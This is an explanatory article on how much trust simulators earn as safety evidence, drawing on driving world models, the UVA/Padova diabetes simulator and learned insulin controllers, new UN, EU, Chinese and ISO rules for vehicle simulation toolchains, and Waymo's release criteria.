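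Both models passed L1, but L1 only requires a model to follow commands significantly more often than chance (12.5%). Vista passed even though two-thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness in a simulator for testing automatic brakes. SMIRK starts pedestrian detection when a collision is four seconds away, and neither model stayed within half a lane of the commanded path for that long.

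Neither model reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues did not compare the models' reactions with real physics or test whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs. They say that general methods for rejecting such inputs do not yet exist, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce. They also present the order of the levels as a proposal that still needs testing.

The amount of this evidence a team needs depends on how it plans to use the simulator. In Sim2Val, a poor simulator mostly wastes effort, because the real results correct the average. They don't correct a verdict on one untested scenario, so the team needs separate grounds for trusting it. Even L4 may not be enough, since it requires only a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and the intersection example shows that a correlation can be very high while individual distances are wrong by more than a metre.

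A network can also produce matching results on real and synthetic images for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from *Quantifying Fidelity*, which compares the parts of a real and a synthetic image that a network relies on. In tests of three perception networks on images from ten generators, the match between a network's outputs on real and synthetic images was a poor indicator of whether it relied on the same features in both. The earlier study had proposed using this comparison to improve the generators, but doing so brought no advantage in this test.

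A learned simulator may also share the blind spots of the system it tests. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of such a simulator as evidence depends on how independent it is from that system and whether it covers the conditions of use. If a pedestrian detector and a world model both learned from footage that showed no one wearing reflective strips, the detector might miss such people and the world model might never generate one. The car would then pass every simulated test, and running more simulations would not reveal the problem.

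## Insulin controllers tested on simulated patients

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. The simulator consists of equations that scientists wrote, unlike a world model. Researchers have since compared the simulator with real patients and revised it.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Taking too little leaves their glucose high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels, while taking too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which deprives the brain of fuel and can be fatal. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it.

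### What the FDA accepted

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built the simulator. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a narrow use for it, which was to submit simulations in place of the animal experiments that normally come before testing a controller on people. In April 2008, the FDA permitted a clinical trial on simulation evidence alone.

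Kovatchev and colleagues write that the FDA had accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments, though later papers often call it "FDA-approved". They also say that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. The simulator had to adequately replace a small animal study, a much lower standard than replacing a clinical trial. Its 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children covered more of the variation between patients than animals could.

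The team had checked that the simulator reproduced how much a dose of insulin lowers glucose in different patients, the glucose levels of children in a clinical trial, and those of adults in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose. They also compared the simulator's sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors. Errors of more than 20 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) made up 8.7% of the real errors and 8.6% of the simulated ones.

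That comparison shows how often large errors occur, but not how long they last. A sensor that reads 25 mg/dl too high for three hours is more dangerous than one that makes the same errors at scattered moments, because the controller keeps giving too much insulin. The simulator makes consecutive errors resemble each other, but its runs of errors could still be shorter than real ones even if the overall frequencies match.

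### A patient as a list of numbers

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the full set of equations. The two at the centre keep track of glucose in the blood (P) and in slower tissues such as muscle and fat (T):

rate of change of P = liver + meal − brain − kidneys − k₁P + k₂T

rate of change of T = k₁P − k₂T − muscle

The words stand for flows of glucose, and k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between the blood and the tissues. Insulin reduces the flow from the liver and increases uptake by muscle and fat. Other equations describe how a meal passes through the stomach and gut, and how long injected insulin takes to reach the blood.

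A virtual patient is a set of values for the 26 free parameters in these equations. Drawing each value independently could produce combinations that no real body has, so the team drew all 26 together from a distribution that preserves the correlations between parameters.

This distribution came from 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal and received infusions containing traceable forms of glucose so that researchers could measure the separate flows. No comparable data existed for people with type 1 diabetes, so the team changed some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production, and assumed that people with diabetes vary as much as people without it. That assumption belongs in D, like the assumptions about pedestrians in the earlier sections.

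### What the controller has to achieve

The main requirement is to maximize time in range, the share of time a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl. A controller also needs separate limits on low glucose. If a patient spends 95% of a day in range, the remaining 72 minutes might be at 185 mg/dl, which is nearly harmless, or at 45 mg/dl, which is an emergency. The simulator therefore reports the time below 70 and below 50 mg/dl as well.

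Engineers can also simulate faults that would be unethical to cause in a patient. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a similar simulator at Cambridge and lists missing sensor data, large calibration errors, unannounced meals and wrong estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) sets out guidelines for simulation tests that could support an application for a human trial.

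In one test, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. A virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 90 mg/dl in 27.5 minutes and reached 70 ten minutes later. By then, the pump would have delivered about 94 units, roughly two days' supply for an average adult, and much of it would not yet have taken effect. An alarm at 90 mg/dl would come too late for this patient. Engineers therefore have a reason to require a limit on how much insulin the pump can deliver, whatever the sensor reads.

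The simulator also reproduced a known weakness of simple feedback controllers. One such controller gave a virtual patient too much insulin after meals and caused low glucose a few hours later, as an earlier study had found in real patients.

### Too little low glucose

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that when more patients tried closed-loop control, they had low glucose much more often than simulated patients did. Underestimating low glucose is an especially serious error in a simulator meant to show whether a controller is safe.

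The 2013 version changed the equation for muscle. In the 2008 version, a given amount of insulin had the same strength at any glucose level. In the 2013 version, its strength increases as glucose falls below the patient's normal level, until glucose reaches 60 mg/dl. The team also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets too low, and lowered the average resting glucose of the virtual patients from about 140 to 120 mg/dl, in line with the targets in their trials.

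*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared both versions with 96 post-meal recordings from 24 real adults. For each recording, all 100 virtual adults received the same meal and insulin as the real person, and the virtual adult with the most similar glucose counted as the match.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
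| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dl | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The 2008 version of the simulator came within 1 mg/dl of real patients' average glucose but produced only about half as many episodes of low glucose. Checking average glucose alone would not have revealed this problem. The comparison also favored the simulator, since it used the best match among 100 virtual patients each time.

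The 2013 version matched the number of episodes much more closely, but its virtual patients spent about 50% more time below 70 mg/dl than the real ones. Its new equation may slightly exaggerate insulin's effect at low glucose. When Dalla Man and colleagues tested that equation on 32 patients, it predicted lower glucose than they measured. They had expected this because the test left out glucagon, but an exaggerated insulin effect would have produced the same result. In a safety test, it is better to predict too much low glucose than too little, although engineers who tune a controller to avoid these false alarms might leave patients' glucose too high.

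Visentin's test replayed recorded insulin doses, so no controller reacted to the virtual patients. The test therefore supports the simulator's equations for the body more directly than its predictions of how controllers will perform. If a controller had set the doses, it might have cut the insulin as soon as a virtual patient's glucose began to fall too far, or a small error in the simulated glucose might have led it to give a very different dose.

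### From one meal to a whole day

Each virtual patient responded to insulin in the same way all day, which real people do not, so no single virtual patient could match a real person's response to both breakfast and dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues say that the FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator only for scenarios with a single meal. The software would run longer scenarios, such as a week of meals, but they consider the results unrealistic, which puts those scenarios outside what driving engineers would call the simulator's operational design domain (ODD).

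Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the simulator in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018) by letting insulin sensitivity change during the day. They also added the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking, and new models of sensor error.

The data on daily changes were limited. Visentin's earlier version of this model sorted 20 patients into seven daily patterns, fewer than three patients per pattern on average, to estimate how common each pattern was. The simulator then reproduced the higher glucose after breakfast seen in the same 20 patients. This shows that the new equations could represent these patients' data, but a test on other patients would be stronger evidence.

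### A network that copies a controller

Many artificial pancreases use model predictive control. Every few minutes, the controller uses a simplified model of the patient to predict glucose under different plans for future doses. It gives the first dose of the best plan, then starts again. The calculation can be too demanding for the small processor in a pump.

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to give the same doses as their existing controller of this kind, without doing that controller's calculation. Learning to copy another controller's decisions is called imitation learning. The plasma controller instead learned by trial and error.

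This also avoids the main difficulty with the pedestrian detector, which had no specification S. Here, the original controller is the specification, so engineers can run both programs on any glucose history and measure how far the network's dose is from the original's, without labelling any data. However, the network will also copy the original's mistakes. Engineers still need closed-loop simulation, because small differences in dose can gradually lead to glucose levels that the network has never seen.

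Fifteen adults then tried both controllers, in random order. According to University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), they stayed in a hotel for two consecutive 20-hour sessions and kept to their usual routines as far as possible. This design, called a randomised crossover trial, compares each participant with themselves, so differences between people matter less. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists the trial as open-label, meaning that people knew which controller was in use.

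Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, a difference of about 12 minutes per session. The network needed about a sixth of the computation.

This is good evidence that the copy worked under supervision for a day, but 15 sessions are far too few to measure rare dangers. Even if none had included a severe low-glucose episode, the true rate could be as high as 18% per session at 95% confidence. The trial also compares two controllers with each other, so it doesn't show how well a simulator would have predicted the results of either.

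Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, hopes that such networks will keep learning from their wearers. That could improve control, but engineers could no longer check a network's doses against the original, because the two would be meant to differ.

### Newer learned controllers

A later network from the same line of work has already been used at home. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes a study by Pryor and colleagues of the AIDANET system. Its network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Six adults used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial system for another.

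Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. With six people, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. However, AIDANET achieved this while doing most of its dosing without information about meals, which the usual systems need. On days when it ran fully automatically, glucose was in range 67.7% of the time.

The researchers also compared the network's small automatic doses with those the original algorithm would have given. In 99% of cases, the difference was less than 0.032 units. That is tiny for one dose, but the differences can add up if they don't cancel out. If the system gives a dose every five minutes and each one is 0.032 units too large, the patient receives an extra 9 units a day, about a fifth of what a typical adult uses. The remaining 1% would be about three doses a day, so the size of those differences matters too.

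The doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dl. This offers limited reassurance, because the insulin that causes low glucose enters the body earlier, while glucose is still normal. Below 70, the controller can stop the pump but can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Comparing doses when glucose is at 110 mg/dl and falling would be more informative.

Other learned controllers have so far been tested only on virtual patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and a separate limit on doses. It was tested on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from Simglucose, an open-source copy of the Virginia and Padua simulator that has 30 patients instead of 300. The FDA's decision concerned the original software and a particular use of it, though the study cites it as a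 sign of the simulator's reliability.

The simulator version matters especially for reinforcement learning. If a simulator produces too little low glucose, as the 2008 version did, a controller trained in it will learn that large doses are safer than they are. Testing the controller in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

### How much evidence a model needs

The FDA published general advice on judging the credibility of simulations 15 years after it accepted the diabetes simulator. When the draft came out, Lenz (2022) quoted the agency as saying that the simulations companies submitted "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting the model. The final version, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

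A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will contribute, which the standard calls the context of use. It then assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be. The diabetes simulator could fall almost anywhere on this scale:

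| Decision | Influence of the simulator | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two controllers to develop further | Moderate, since later tests can overrule it | Mostly wasted work |
| Whether to begin a supervised trial | High, if there are no animal tests | Limited, since staff can stop the pump and give sugar |
| Whether to sell a controller without a clinical trial | Very high | Severe, for example low glucose during sleep |

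In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator for the decision in the middle row. The same equations and validation data would be far too weak to support the decision in the last row.

The evidence includes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with reality. The company must also show that the validation is relevant to the intended use. For example, a close match after single meals is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate over a week at home. Rules for vehicle simulators require similar evidence.

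According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not standalone machine-learning models. It therefore covers the diabetes equations, even when the controller being tested is a neural network. A machine-learning simulator trained on patients' glucose records would need a different justification.

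### Easier than driving, but still incomplete

An insulin controller has a much simpler job than a self-driving car. It mostly reads one glucose value every few minutes and sets an insulin dose, whereas a pedestrian detector has to interpret an image. Researchers also largely agree on what counts as good glucose control, so they can compare trials directly. The driving researchers in earlier sections each had to write their own rules.

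Insulin controllers also leave more time to correct a mistake. SMIRK had about a second to avoid one of its collisions, but the most sensitive virtual patient took over half an hour to reach 70 mg/dl, even with the pump stuck at full speed. In a hotel or hospital, staff can usually step in before a mistake becomes dangerous, so it is acceptable to test an unproven controller on the people who will use it, while tests at GoMentum had to use a dummy.

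However, the simulator's published equations have no term for exercise, illness or alcohol, all of which can change how much insulin someone needs. When Visentin fitted the model to day-long recordings from 47 patients, he had to leave out the part after their exercise session. In 2022, *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* still gave the simulator's lack of exercise as a reason to use a different one. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019) had introduced that other simulator, which used data from 20 patients to build virtual patients that can exercise.

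Exercise often lowers glucose, sometimes for hours afterwards. A controller may give insulin for lunch without any information that the patient is about to go for a run. Simulating more patients won't test whether the controller handles this safely unless some of those patients exercise.

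## Rules for trusting a vehicle simulator

The FDA accepted the insulin simulator for one narrow use, and under its later guidance, the evidence a simulation needs depends on the decision the simulation supports. In June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted two regulations that take a similar approach to self-driving vehicles. Under these regulations, a manufacturer that offers simulation results as evidence of safety must also give authorities reasons to trust the simulator.

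### Two regulations with different legal force

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) both cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving for at least part of a trip. There are two regulations because Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States.

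WP.29 has voted for Regulation 185, but it is legally still a draft and not yet in force. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 and notified the member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object.

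GTR 26 needed only the vote in June, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and to give written reasons if it finds it cannot. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

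Foretellix, which sells testing software, explains in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that Regulation 185 applies to levels 3 to 5 on the usual scale of driving automation. These range from cars that still need someone ready to take over to cars that never do. The regulation does not cover driver assistance, so a car with only an emergency brake like SMIRK would not need this approval. UNECE's earlier rule for driver assistance, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has its own annex on simulator credibility.

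### What the manufacturer has to document

Both regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and the monitoring of vehicles in use than on a list of tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), summarises this explanation from the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group. The law firm Sidley (2026), in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise describes the regulations as relying on a structured argument rather than a single performance figure.

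A simulator usually consists of several programs, such as a sensor model, a vehicle model and a traffic model. The rules call this combination a toolchain. A change to GTR 26 in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by rFpro, which sells driving simulators, the draft also requires manufacturers to describe the toolchain's assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results.

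Trust in a simulator also depends on the people and data behind it. During the drafting, the carmakers' association OICA proposed clarifying what manufacturers must disclose about personnel and which validation data they must keep, according to GlobalAutoRegs. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) recommends documenting each part of a toolchain separately. For crash simulation, SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026) sets out a similar assessment that includes the team's expertise, the origin of the data and the management of new releases. The earlier cases illustrate failures in most of these areas.

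| What the manufacturer documents | Problem in an earlier case |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | The insulin simulator could run a week of meals, but its developers considered the results unrealistic |
| Limits and assumptions | The plasma simulator left out power supplies that could get stuck at zero |
| Comparison with physical tests | The simulated model car turned left much too sharply, probably because the team had tuned it on right turns |
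| Uncertainty | One simulated pedestrian crossing failed by only 27 cm, in a set-up whose results changed from run to run |
| Origin of the data | The insulin simulator's parameters came mainly from people without diabetes |
| Version of the simulator | The 2008 and 2013 insulin simulators produced different amounts of low glucose from the same meals and doses |
| Staff competence | Someone had to decide which simulated motorway crashes were valid failures |

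Documenting a simulator's limits helps only if the tests stay within them. A manufacturer could honestly describe how it validated its brake model on dry roads, then use the model for tests in the rain. The authority has to compare the simulator's scope with each use of its results. The authority also relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, which according to UN News must cover the system's whole life, including later changes.

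### From the simulator to the safety case

In a safety case, simulation results are evidence for particular claims, such as that the vehicle responds safely when another car cuts in. Regulation 185, as quoted by Foretellix, requires the manufacturer to explain how it generates and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. The manufacturer must also choose a measure of how well the tests cover the ODD and set a target for it. Assessors then judge whether the virtual, track and road results together provide enough coverage, including at the ODD's boundaries.

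Road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence the assessors must combine, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. The limitation is only that mileage alone doesn't show which situations the car has encountered.

High coverage does not by itself make a car safe. A manufacturer could divide the ODD into 1,000 situations and pass ten tests in each, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in any one situation. Simulated tests also don't cover situations that the simulator can't reproduce. For example, tests with pedestrians wearing reflective strips would mean little if the camera model showed the strips as ordinary white cloth. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and compliance with traffic rules,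 and warns that none of these is enough alone.

Authorities can check the manufacturer's evidence with confirmatory tests. Under guidance the Commission proposed in April, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they would choose scenarios to suit the driving feature, its ODD and the safety case. These tests could be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. A virtual test in the manufacturer's own simulator could expose misreported results, but it would repeat any error in the simulator. Detecting false confidence in the simulator requires physical tests, but GTR 26's detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply only when an authority conducts or requires such tests.

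Even a physical test may not settle a disagreement. GlobalAutoRegs notes that SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, except for road tests that cannot be repeated exactly. Repeated track runs can also vary widely, as they did at GoMentum, so one run with a different result would not show that the manufacturer was wrong.

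Monitoring continues after approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and that vehicles must carry a data recorder. If a manufacturer recreates a reported collision in its simulator, it has something close to a paired test, and a simulated pass would reveal false confidence. But these reports cover only events that went badly in reality, so they cannot show how many simulated failures are false alarms.

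Collisions are rare, so regulators also want indicators that give earlier warning. In October 2026, the Commission presented results from a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Most alarms from either indicator would still be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. The scores might also differ for cars that do not drive like people.

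### A specification for the simulator itself

A month later, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses how the simulator performs, how its developers built it and how people use it.

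A simulator's development process, performance and use can each fail while the other two are sound. A simulator might match every track test because its developers adjusted it until it did, which is a weakness in the development process. Another might be accurate and well documented, but an engineer might use it to simulate driving in snow when its developers had checked it only in dry weather. If ISO had looked only at performance, a manufacturer could have qualified a simulator once and then used it for anything.

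The specification can support evidence submitted under Regulation 185, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Siddartha Khastgir, who co-led work on the specification, also co-wrote the study which found that networks relied on different features in real and synthetic images. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving company that contributed to the specification, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. World models would be an obvious candidate, since their accuracy can vary between scenes in ways that are hard to describe in advance.

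### What simulated cut-ins would have to show

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use 10,000 simulated cut-ins as evidence that its motorway driving system avoids collisions. It first has to define which cut-ins the system must handle, since no car can avoid a collision in all of them. The minimum-gap rule that Humeniuk and colleagues used is one way to do this. The manufacturer also has to justify its ranges of speeds, gaps, weather and vehicle types, and include failures such as a blocked sensor.

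It then has to identify the parts of the simulator that affect the result. The most important are probably how soon the sensors detect the other car moving over, how quickly the brakes respond and how other drivers cut in. A sensor handbook of the kind TechWorks recommends would cover sensor detection. The handbook has to show that the sensor model is credible within the particular simulator, because a good radar model can still give wrong results if another program feeds it unrealistic reflections.

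Paired tests on a track come next. SVS FEM describes a possible scheme for crash tests in which engineers simulate the case before the physical test and again afterwards. This order would suit cut-ins too. Predicting first prevents the engineers from adjusting the simulator to fit a known result, and the second simulation can use the cars' actual speeds and timings.

Suppose that in 20 pairs, with the other car travelling 5 m/s slower, the simulated car's smallest gap is 0.5 m too large on average and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 m. If these figures were exact and the errors followed a normal distribution, a buffer of

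0.5 + 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 1.8 m

would cover 95% of the errors. But the figures come from only 20 pairs. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of the errors, the manufacturer has to replace 1.645 with about 2.4, which increases the buffer to 2.4 m. A simulated car that keeps 2 m away from the other car would then not count as a pass.

That buffer would be too small for cut-ins with a larger speed difference. If the errors arise because the simulated sensors respond too early, they grow with the closing speed. Responding a tenth of a second early causes an error of 0.5 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 1.5 m at 15 m/s, so the buffer would have to triple to about 7 m. The manufacturer therefore needs pairs from the full range of closing speeds, or must restrict the simulator's scope to small speed differences.

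Suppose that, with suitable buffers, 9,700 of the 10,000 runs pass clearly, 260 come too close to count as passes and 40 end in a collision. The 9,700 can support the safety case. The other 300 need further analysis, track tests or a change to the driving system. The manufacturer can't dismiss the 40 collisions as simulator errors without evidence, and it can't report 0.4% as a collision rate unless each kind of cut-in occurs as often in the simulation as on real roads.

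If the manufacturer later retrains the driving network, it can repeat all 10,000 simulations overnight. It should also repeat at least some of the 20 track tests and their matching simulations, because those compared simulation and reality only for the old network. A flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old network might affect the new one. The manufacturer could easily overlook this if its version records cover changes to the simulator but not to the system under test.

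The authority could also ask about cut-ins that the manufacturer left out, such as a motorcycle cutting in during heavy rain. SAE proposed in April that authorities should be able to request such variations within the toolchain's abilities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the toolchain cannot simulate heavy rain, the manufacturer has to run that test on a track or the safety case is incomplete. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer can compare the smallest distances in real cut-ins with those in simulated ones. If cars come within 3 m twice as often as predicted, either the simulator or the assumptions about traffic must be wrong.

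### The EU and Chinese rules

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets criteria for assessing validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, and requires safety management and reporting from vehicles in use. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published technical guidance on assessing the credibility of simulators. A later addendum, JRC (2025), includes guidance on the approval authority's own tests.

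China's new standard is more specific. It requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, track and road tests during development, as 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) reports in *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验*. The inspection then has three parts: the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, its safety file, and confirmatory tests by an outside laboratory. Separate national standards describe how to run the simulated, track and road tests.

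| | UN Regulation 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | China's GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft until the end of January 2027, unless too many countries object | In force | Mandatory, planned to apply from 1 July 2027 |
| Systems covered | Levels 3 to 5 | Fully automated vehicles | Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking |
| Who checks the tests | Approval authority or its technical service | Approval authority | Outside testing laboratory |

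Like the UN regulations, the Chinese standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent driver, and it specifies that the driver is paying attention. The main difference is that Regulation 185 lets manufacturers select scenarios and justify the selection, while China has created a unified set.

A shared set of scenarios makes it easier to compare two cars, and a manufacturer cannot leave out the scenarios its car handles badly. But manufacturers know what is in the set and can train for it, much as the repaired braking system may have learned to recognise CARLA's few child figures. It is probably best to combine a public set with tests the manufacturer has not seen.

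### Who decides what is good enough

The coverage provisions that Foretellix quotes contain no numbers. Manufacturers set their own targets, and the authority decides whether the coverage is "reasonable". Manufacturers also have to estimate and explain a simulator's errors, but this doesn't require keeping them below a limit.

The Commission's proposed guidance became even less quantitative in April. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised text encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose, but no longer refers to statistical methods for deciding sample sizes. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Since members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer would have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

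Guidance meant to help authorities interpret the rules more consistently will probably arrive late. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after Regulation 185 is due to enter into force. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

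Some of this flexibility is justified. The Commission's proposal notes that the variety of scenarios depends on the vehicle's use and ODD. A slow shuttle on one fixed route needs fewer scenarios than a taxi that drives all over a city. The two regulations also have to work under different national certification systems. In the United States, the association of motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), supported performance-based requirements over more prescriptive ones. A fixed test would also become outdated as driving systems change, and the motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), expects the rules to need continued refinement.

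These reasons justify leaving the number of scenarios open, but they are weaker reasons for letting each manufacturer decide how to report its simulator's errors. Without setting a single limit for all vehicles, regulators could require every manufacturer to state how many paired tests it ran, how many disagreed and in which direction.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticizes the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 more broadly. He argues that because the regulation relies on road tests and surveillance after sale, it removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and putting it into use. The approval process leaves the main uncertainties unresolved, so in his view the public become subjects in an experiment that never ends. Much of this argument would also apply to Regulation 185, which relies heavily on monitoring vehicles in use.

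Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, which no manufacturer could drive before launch. Even after launch, a monitored fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need five and a half years to cover that distance. But regulators can limit how many people face the risk in the meantime, for example by approving a small fleet first and agreeing in advance which results would stop it from growing.

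Learned systems make the problem harder because they change often and can be difficult to inspect. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, partly to avoid having to approve every model update again. Retraining can bring back old faults, so those processes would at least have to include rerunning the old tests. Japan has started a separate discussion about systems in which one network does all the driving, because it can be hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

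## Waymo's driverless service

By the end of June 2026, taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just under the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo has also published papers on how it tests its software before release, much of it in simulation, so outsiders can compare the tests with what happened afterwards.

### How Waymo approves a release

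Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo, their employer, checks before it puts a new version of its driving system on the road. Some concern cybersecurity or the engineering process. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Whether the car does at least as well as a reference driver when someone else causes a conflict |
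| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against human rates |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it should not |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and predicted violations per mile or per encounter against targets |
| High severity | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries |
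| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend part or all of it |

Each criterion has an owner who reports the results. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion outranks the others, and failing one seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. The board can approve a release with limits, for example by capping the fleet's mileage or introducing the software gradually in each city. If the simulation results for the new version were wrong, a gradual introduction exposes fewer people to the mistake.

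The paper leaves out the numerical targets, which Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators would first have to agree on. Readers can therefore see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. This matters especially for traffic rules, because if the target for a rule is a success rate below 100% per encounter, a release could meet it even though Waymo expects the cars to break that rule occasionally.

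### A driver who never looks away

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the first criterion in detail. The tests cover situations where another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares its car with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. No real driver is always like this, so the standard is stricter than average human driving.

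The model driver reacts after

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. Waymo fitted the line to data on real drivers and can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept. At 30 mph, the top speed limit in the San Francisco service at the time, a reduction of 0.2 seconds means that the model driver starts braking 2.7 m earlier. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, but the paper does not give the values. The model driver also gets the best result out of braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a real driver has to pick one.

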